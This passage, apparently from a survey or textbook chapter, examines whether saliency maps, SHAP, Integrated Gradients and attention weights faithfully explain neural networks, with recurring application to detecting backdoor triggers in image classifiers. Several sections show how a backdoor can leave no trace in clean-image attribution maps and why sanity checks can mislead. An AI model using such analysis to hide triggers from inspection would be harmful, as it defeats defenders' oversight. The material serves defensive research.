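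Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did, as measured by SSIM. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM builds its map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, which stay the same until the randomisation reaches that layer. This matters for the backdoor defences SentiNet and NT-ML, which both rely on Grad-CAM maps.

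### Why Integrated Gradients looked unchanged

The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed a recognisable bird shape after several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The explanation came out of a dispute over an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which concluded that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In response, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the scores and counting pixels whose score is zero in every network.

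Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation of the absolute scores close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off near 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the image itself, since two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same image, had an average correlation of 0.424.

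For example, suppose a digit has a bright pixel of value 0.9 and a dim one of value 0.2. If the average slopes are both +1 in the trained network, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. If they are −1 and +1 in the random network, the scores are −0.9 and 0.2. The bright pixel's score has opposite signs in the two networks, but a heatmap of absolute values is the same for both.

Rescaling also hides a difference between trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the scores approached zero as they randomised the network. But software usually stretches each heatmap over the full range of colours, so a map of tiny scores looks as strong as any other. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy. Their reply holds for the signed scores, but someone looking at an unsigned heatmap still sees mostly the photograph.

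Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed the role of the input by removing the multiplication by the input. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of maps that kept the multiplication. On a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed completely, with a median similarity near zero. Such a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum over that list, so the positive and negative parts tend to cancel. How a method performs on photographs therefore doesn't show how it will perform on text.

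The multiplication is a particular problem for backdoor heatmaps. The pixels in a white square differ as much as possible from a black baseline, so an unsigned Integrated Gradients map would tend to highlight the square even if the network had never been trained on a poisoned image.

### Recovered images and edges

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation produces a map that is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

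The map is built up patch by patch. For an image patch $y$, it adds up the filters $w$ that respond to the patch, meaning those with $w^\top y > 0$. Guided Backpropagation gives these filters only positive or zero coefficients, so their average direction survives, and for random Gaussian filters that direction is the patch itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w^\top y > 0\,] \propto y$$

In the plain gradient, positive and negative coefficients are equally likely, so they cancel and leave noise. The theorem is about random weights and doesn't apply directly to trained ones. But Nie and colleagues also found that in a trained network, the Guided Backpropagation map of a cat photograph hardly changed when they computed it for a different class.

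Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several related methods also ignore the later layers. These include common versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards and divides it among the inputs to each layer. At every layer, some of these methods multiply the score by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices gives an output in nearly the same direction whatever the input. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) three times turns (1, 0) into (14, 13) and (0, 1) into (13, 14). On one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

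Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no neural network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A map that neatly outlines an object is therefore no evidence that the network recognised the object.

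Even the plain gradient can pick out edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform patch of sky, the same ones are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, whether the filter is trained or random.

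None of this proves that saliency methods are edge detectors, and a trained classifier may well use edges. The risk is that a person who sees a familiar outline will infer more about the network than the map shows. A checkerboard trigger has sharp edges against almost any photograph, so an edge detector would outline it even if the network had no backdoor.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a good method can fail the test because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test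 it on.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the espresso.

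On all of these, Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed between trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Plain gradients did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

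They judged the maps by eye and published only example images, but they knew the right answer because they had built the tasks. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on training, but the finding that it barely does so on ordinary photographs still stands. A road sign stamped with a white square resembles their two-object images, since either the sign or the square could determine the output. Comparison with a random network is therefore more informative for a backdoor heatmap than for a map of a lone digit.

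### Noise can pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that useless maps can do very well in the weight test. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero and thus a very low SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

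Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above can't either, so the grass should stay dark on the map. They found that randomising one layer of a ResNet, a network with connections that skip past layers, hardly changed the class scores, so an accurate map shouldn't change much either. Strong activations also tend to dominate the input to the next layer, whatever its weights are. By their formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size and the weights are random, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

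Conflicting results from the weight test and another test prompted this analysis. The other test hides parts of the image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records how quickly the class score falls. On three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking expected from the weight test. Binder and colleagues accept that hiding parts of an image has its own problems, because the damaged images are unlike real ones. But a fully or partly random network isn't a realistic model either. They recommend using the weight test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank methods.

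### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the weight test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. The averaging removes much of the noise that had made gradient methods look better, so they did worse on this version. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

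Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into a histogram, measures the histogram's entropy $\xi$ (how evenly the scores spread over the bins), and calculates how much the entropy rises when every weight is random:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat{e}$ is the random network's. A random network should give a less orderly map. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, but in a few settings it also ranked a purely random map above Grad-CAM and some other methods.

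A histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the high scores moved from the white square to the road sign but the mix of high and low scores stayed the same, Efficient MPRT would not detect the change, even though it would matter to a backdoor researcher.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones altered them. All three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the new versions usually scored higher than the original. The maps from every saliency method they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check of sensitivity.

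Researchers still use the weight test regularly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM in response to Binder and colleagues and reports rank correlation and edge directions instead. This change doesn't solve the noise problem, because independent noise also has a rank correlation near zero.

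A saliency map can pass or fail a randomisation test depending on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can stay high for smooth maps without negative values even when their peaks differ. For example, the maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10) peak in different places but have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

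*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for weather-forecasting networks, compares the trained network's map with maps produced using five sets of random weights. It also compares each map with the input. If the trained and random maps both resemble the input, their similarity to each other probably comes from the input.

### What a failure or a pass means

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or data that don't affect its output, and that researchers can reject a method if an invariance conflicts with their purpose. Someone comparing a poisoned network with its repaired copy needs a map that responds to the weights the repair changed. If randomizing those weights doesn't change the map, it can't show that the repair worked, although it might still be useful for outlining objects.

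Randomising every layer above the mapped one would leave the activation-based attention maps of Neural Attention Distillation unchanged, so for some purposes these maps fail the randomisation test. Before rejecting a method altogether for such a failure, though, a researcher should check whether it came from absolute values, skip connections or a task with only one object to highlight.

A pass shows much less, only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and noisy maps pass easily. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. A network with random weights also differs from a poisoned one in nearly every way, so a difference between their maps may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A closer comparison would be the same kind of network trained on clean data and shown the same stamped image. If its map also highlighted the white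 square, the highlight in the poisoned network's map would not be a sign of a backdoor.

### An untrained network as a control

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, November 2026) provides a good example of such a control. It tests a network with a fixed rule added to each layer, modelled on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to their neighbours. Cohen and Gilmore report, among other benefits, that saliency maps highlight the object instead of the background.

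They measured this with the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the average gradient per pixel on the object and the average off it. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the average gradient is ten times as large on the object. On MNIST, their convolutional network scored +1.13 with the rule and +0.47 without it, which suggests that the rule taught the network to use the digit. They then computed the score for untrained networks and tested all the trained ones by replacing either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise.

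| | Convolutional, with rule | Convolutional, plain | Fully connected, with rule | Fully connected, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map score, trained | +1.13 | +0.47 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| Map score, untrained | +0.89 | +1.09 | +0.36 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy, clean images (%) | 98.8 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 98.4 |
| Accuracy, noise on the digit (%) | 60.5 | 74.4 | 85.3 | 94.4 |
| Accuracy, noise on the background (%) | 96.3 | 67.0 | 79.8 | 96.9 |

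The convolutional network with the rule had most of its preference for the digit before training. The plain convolutional network favoured the digit even more strongly when untrained, and training weakened that preference. The fixed rule also gives the gradient a separate path, which is strongest near the digit's strokes. This path doesn't explain the convolutional network's preference, because the trained network's score rose from +1.13 to +1.28 when Cohen and Gilmore blocked the path.

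They rely mainly on the noise test, which uses no gradients, and treat the maps as supporting evidence, because a gradient measures sensitivity and not reliance. For the convolutional network with the rule, noise on the digit was very damaging and noise on the background was almost harmless, which agrees with its map. The noise test isn't a pure measure of reliance, because noise on a black background also adds bright specks that a network might mistake for strokes.

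The map for the fully connected network with the rule was misleading. It favoured the digit over the background by about five to one, but noise on the background reduced the network's accuracy more than noise on the digit did. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the gradient's path through the fixed rule, the gradient almost vanished, so the map had shown the sensitivity built into the rule rather than what the network relied on. Comparing the network with an untrained one would not have revealed the problem, because training had raised its score from +0.36 to +0.71.

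## Can a saliency map tell you how the output would change?

A map that depends on what the network learned can still mislead someone who uses it to predict the network's behaviour. People often infer from a bright region that brightening or covering that part of the image will raise or lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guesses when they are based on Integrated Gradients or SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods.

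### Two models with the same score

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises with a slope of 4 until it reaches 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −2, passing through 1 at $x = 1$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
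| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at x = 1 | 1 | −2 |

Model B's slope is 4 over half of the path from the baseline and −2 over the other half, so it averages 1, the same as model A's. Someone who took the positive score to mean that increasing $x$ increases the output would be right about model A but wrong about model B. The score correctly measures how much the output differs between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but it doesn't determine what happens near $x = 1$. Any other complete method would give the same score, because with a single feature completeness requires the score to equal the whole difference.

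SHAP applies the rule from economics that averages over the orders in which features could be added. Let $v(J, x)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $J$ keep their values from the input $x$ and the others take values from background data. The score of feature $j$, out of $d$ features, is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{J \not\ni j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\Big(v(J \cup \{j\}, x) - v(J, x)\Big)$$

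Each term is the change in average output when feature $j$ joins the set $J$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $J$ come before $j$.

A SHAP score averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be fixed, and this can hide the effect completely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of a model with two features and an average output of ¾. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of ¼. Fixing feature 2 first raises it to 5/4, and then fixing feature 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of ¼. These changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a SHAP score of zero even though fixing it changes the average output in both orders.

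### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, extended here to methods such as SHAP that compare the input with a whole distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mu}[f(X')]$$

Integrated Gradients is the case where $\mu$ is a single point. The second property is linearity, which here concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. A linear method gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $g_j$ were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix every score for such a model:

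$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X'_j)]$$

Bilodeau and colleagues then treated reading a saliency map as a hypothesis test. The person reading the map has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a small increase in feature $j$ would raise the output, and a rule for answering it from the scores, such as "yes if the score is positive". The rule's sensitivity is how often it answers yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is how often it answers no when no is correct. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the map and answers yes at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1 for random guessing, and would add up to 2 for a perfect rule.

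There are two assumptions:

1. The question is about the model's behaviour over a limited range of the feature's values around the input, and at least some of the baseline lies outside that range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough that behaviour inside the range doesn't settle behaviour outside it. A class that contains all piecewise linear functions is rich enough, and ReLU networks can represent any of these if they are large enough.

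Under these assumptions, every rule for answering the question from a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof generalises the two models in the table. It uses one model that rises near the input and one that falls, both depending only on feature $j$, so every other feature scores zero. The score of feature $j$ is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing either model outside the range changes that average without affecting the answer to the question, so the models can be adjusted until their scores are equal. Any rule based on these scores must then answer yes with the same probability $h$ for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $h$ because of the rising model, and its specificity is at most $1 - h$ because of the falling one.

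Because the two maps are identical, this argument covers any rule for interpreting them, however complex, including a second neural network trained to do so. It also covers other questions about how a model behaves near an input. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to finding spurious features, which are features a model uses that are unrelated to its task, and to recourse, which means telling a person what to change to get a different decision.

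*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the theorem is about what people can infer from methods that have both.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that any rule will fail on some pair of models in the class, but that pair might look nothing like a network trained on photographs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with trained models on eight datasets, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as only about contrived functions, though they don't show how often the methods fail on other networks.

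### Asking the model directly

They propose instead to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. For models A and B, evaluating the output at 0.9 and 1.1 shows the difference that Integrated Gradients missed. They found that this repeated evaluation can outperform many complex attribution methods. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviewed the history of saliency, attention and graph explanations in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and similarly concluded that none is reliable independently of the task.

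The number of random changes you need to test depends on how rare the behaviour is. If at least 5% of the possible changes to a patch would flip the prediction, the chance that none of 60 random changes flips it is at most $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. A network that classifies thousands of images a second can test 60 changes in a fraction of a second.

An unknown trigger is much harder to find by random search. If a backdoor needs nine particular pixels to be in the brightest tenth of their range, and each pixel is set at random, only one attempt in a billion will activate it on average. Direct evaluation therefore works well only when a defender has a suspected trigger to test.

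### A backdoor missing from every clean map

Maps of clean images don't solve the search problem either. Let $t$ be a feature that measures how strongly the trigger is present, from 0 to 1, and let $x$ stand for the rest of the image. Suppose the score for the attacker's class is

$$f(x, t) = g(x) + 10\max(0,\, t - 0.9)$$

On a clean input, $t = 0$. A slight increase in $t$ leaves the second term at zero, so the gradient for $t$ is zero. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of $t = 0$ also gives zero, because the feature equals its baseline. Yet setting $t$ to 1 raises the score by 1. With a coefficient of 1,000 instead of 10, it would raise the score by 100, and with a coefficient of 0 there would be no backdoor. The three models have identical gradient and Integrated Gradients maps for every clean image, so you could not use these maps to tell the models apart, even with a large clean dataset.

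The trigger does show up on a triggered input ($t = 1$), where the gradient for $t$ is 10 and its Integrated Gradients score is 1. Integrated Gradients can also reveal the trigger on a clean input, with a score of −1, if the baseline is $t = 1$, but choosing that baseline requires knowing the trigger.

SHAP's result depends on the background data. If every background input is clean, $t$ scores zero. If 1% of them have the full trigger, the second term averages 0.01 over the background, and $t$ scores −0.01 on a clean input. A defender who draws the background from the poisoned training set therefore gets a signal, but one only a hundredth the size of the effect.

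The same holds inside a network when the unit that detects the trigger outputs zero on clean images. The unit then adds nothing to an activation-based attention map or to Grad-CAM's weighted sum. In a trained network, the unit may instead respond weakly to clean images. Their maps could then contain a trace of it, but the trace might not be visible, or people might not recognise it.

### Gradients and other maps outside the theorem

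Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the table, the gradient at $x = 1$ correctly distinguishes the rising model from the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the gradient as an exception because it can show how the output responds to small enough changes.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect correctly depends on the model. Model B's gradient of −2 implies that lowering $x$ raises the output. This holds for any decrease of less than 0.75, but at $x = 0.25$ the output is back to its starting value of 1, and for smaller $x$ it is below 1. If the peak were right next to the input, the gradient would be the same, but the prediction would fail after a tiny decrease. Someone who sees only the gradient can't tell how far its prediction holds.

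Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider a person who knows what class of functions a model belongs to and what it predicts at one input, and who then receives an explanation of that prediction. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough finite random sample of other inputs, it can rule out some combination of predictions that was possible before. This is a low bar, and they describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

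They proved that gradients do not meet the standard for the class of all differentiable functions, or even for functions whose slope cannot exceed a fixed limit. Any function that fits the sample can always be bent around the explained input, in a region too small to contain any sample point, until it has the required gradient. A bend 0.001 wide can turn a slope of +1 into −2 while changing the output by less than 0.002. Many of their results also apply to any explanation that can be computed from the raw gradient.

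SHAP uses outputs from a much larger part of the input space, but it also fails for decision trees of unlimited depth, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. For gradients and SHAP on these model classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative.

That last result depends on a strict standard, under which an explanation counts only if it rules out functions with certainty. A hundred maps might still be good evidence if training rarely produces functions with tiny, sharp bends, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. They also limit their claims to tabular data, where each feature has a fixed meaning such as age or income, and leave open the implications for image classifiers.

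Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM or activation-based attention maps, since neither produces scores for the input features that add up to a difference in output. That doesn't make them safer to rely on. Activation-based maps ignore the later layers, so the same map can occur however the output responds. A Grad-CAM map depends on the activations and gradients at a single input, so two networks that match in these have the same map even if they behave differently at nearby inputs. As Günther and colleagues point out, people can also manipulate explanations, so a model's maps may change while its predictions stay the same.

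Comparing maps from different networks is also risky, because small differences between the heatmaps of two separately trained networks may come only from the random seed. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can order every pair, stay stable when the model is retrained, and be faithful to each trained model. If two equally good models use a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the pair is wrong for one of them. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but meant reporting some features as tied. Their result concerns importance over a whole dataset, but a similar problem may affect heatmaps because neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated.

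### What extra knowledge about the model adds

Each of these negative results depends on allowing the model to be almost any function. With a limit on how fast its slope can change, a gradient becomes useful. Suppose the slope at the input is $s$ and cannot change by more than $\beta$ per unit of the feature. Then for a step of size $\delta$,

$$\left|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - s\delta\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\delta^2$$

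If $s = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.08 and 0.12. For a step of 1, the change could be anywhere between −1 and 3, so even its direction is unknown. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for functions with limits on both the slope and its rate of change, and that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

A ReLU network doesn't satisfy the limit on slope changes, because it is made of linear pieces and its slope can jump where they meet. Within one piece, though, the gradient gives the exact response to any change. A researcher who knew how far the current piece extends could use the map safely up to that distance, but the heatmap alone doesn't show it.

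If the model is close to linear, the choice of method hardly matters. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) studied methods that are complete, give zero to features the model ignores, and give a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores. They showed that any such method's scores for a smooth model equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature times the number of features. For a linear model, the remainder is zero and all these methods agree. For an image with thousands of pixels, though, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

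SHAP scores permit exact forecasts for additive models, which are sums of functions that each use one feature. For other models, forecasts based on the scores can be wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a model that predicts heart disease. The paper plots the SHAP score for age against age for a patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores rise with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if they were older. But increasing only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The plot shows only the score for age, while the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age.

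They propose adding a card to each explanation that lists which conclusions are safe to draw. For every patient in the group, the card's provider varies the age, runs the model and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The SHAP plot is a fair guide to the model's behaviour in that region if the range between these changes is narrow, but not if it is wide. The range comes from evaluating the model directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommended as an alternative, so the SHAP plot is reliable only where the model's outputs confirm it.

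Günther and colleagues also proved that if each feature's SHAP score depends little on the other features within a region, the model is nearly additive there. If the variance in each score that its own feature leaves unexplained is at most $\varepsilon$, an additive model fits with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, which is a typical error of at most 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so $d^2$ is over nine million, and the bound is too loose to be useful for pixel heatmaps unless $\varepsilon$ is extremely small.

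Anyone using SHAP also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes interventional SHAP, which replaces absent features without regard to the ones that remain, from conditional SHAP, which replaces them with values that tend to occur alongside the ones that remain. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 half the time, and the model's output is the first feature. When both are 1, interventional SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives each 0.25, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. Only the interventional scores reflect the fact that changing the second feature alone would leave the output the same. In a poisoned training set where the white square mostly appears on one kind of road sign, conditional SHAP could give the square a nonzero score even if the network's output doesn't depend on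 it.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features in a sentiment classification task. SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects, and local attribution did better. We would expect this pattern from models A and B, but the study used too few features to rule out modest real effects.

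A better baseline can bring Integrated Gradients closer to answering the question a person has in mind. For a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives them scores of 0 and 1. Each pair of scores correctly divides up the change in output from its own baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which is about medical data, argues for baselines close to a true counterfactual, such as the same patient without the disease. It proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, a closer baseline gives a smaller upper bound on the error relative to the ideal scores, though the error itself need not be smaller.

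For a stamped road sign, the ideal baseline would be the same photograph without the white square. Every pixel outside the square would then score zero, and the scores inside it would add up to the change in output that the square causes. A defender who has both photographs can measure that change by running the network on each, and needs the map only to divide it among the pixels.

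## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

Researchers disagree about whether large attention weights mark the words that a model's output depends on. A heatmap of the weights can look like a direct view of what the model used, because it accurately shows values from the computation itself, whereas a saliency map is usually computed after the network has produced its output.

### Weight and contribution

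As the earlier example with positions A and B showed, a position with a small attention weight can contribute more to a layer's output than one with a large weight, if its value is large enough. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, an early transformer language model. They wrote the output of one attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) as

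$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the value after the head's final transformation. They took the length of $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ as the contribution. Earlier work had found that BERT puts large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separator tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not smaller weights, so a heatmap of weights would miss the difference.

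They then used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match words across the two languages. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Contribution is the better measure here, but it describes only one step of the model's computation. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use a head's output.

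Information also mixes across layers. Suppose the first layer of a model copies the content of "not" into the position of "good", and the second layer puts all its attention weight on "good". A heatmap of the second layer would highlight only "good", even though the output also depends on "not".

### Different weights, same prediction

The experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the debate. Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news stories, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so the state at each word could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then averaged these states. For comparison, they also trained models with a simple encoder that processes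 each word separately.

Jain and Wallace first tested whether attention weights ranked words in the same order as gradients did, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. The mean τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes for the recurrent networks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple encoder. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 means that the two rankings agree on 54% of word pairs, barely more than chance, while 0.84 means that they agree on 92%. When Jain and Wallace instead deleted one word at a time and measured the change in output, the correlations for the recurrent networks were just as weak. The gap between the encoders suggests that mixing is the main cause, because a word's state in a recurrent network also contains information from other words, so a weight on that state is not a weight on that word alone.

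Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would have changed the prediction. For one scathing film review, the model gave the word "waste" a large weight and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the output almost the same. For the film review, the search moved the attention to the word "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Every dataset contained many texts with such alternatives. Shuffling the weights changed the output a lot mainly in the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

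A simple case shows how this can happen. If the recurrent network has spread the same information so evenly that every state equals $h$, the attention layer outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_j h = h$$

whatever the weights are, because they add up to 1. Real states differ from each other, but the closer they are, the less the weights matter.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground-truth measure of importance either, and that the model's own attention layer might never produce the alternative weights they found.

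### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the argument from alternative weights. They argued that attention weights cannot be treated as independent of the rest of the model, because the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible. The average film review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, which the model reduces to a single score. Many sets of weights could give that score, but the model computed and used a particular one.

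Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One was to make all the attention weights equal and retrain the model. If it performs just as well, learned attention wasn't necessary, and shuffling the weights reveals little. On IMDb, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.902 to 0.879. On two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01, so they excluded those datasets from the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

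Another test was to train the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary when nothing else changes. They varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

To find alternatives that a real model would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. For each text, its loss was

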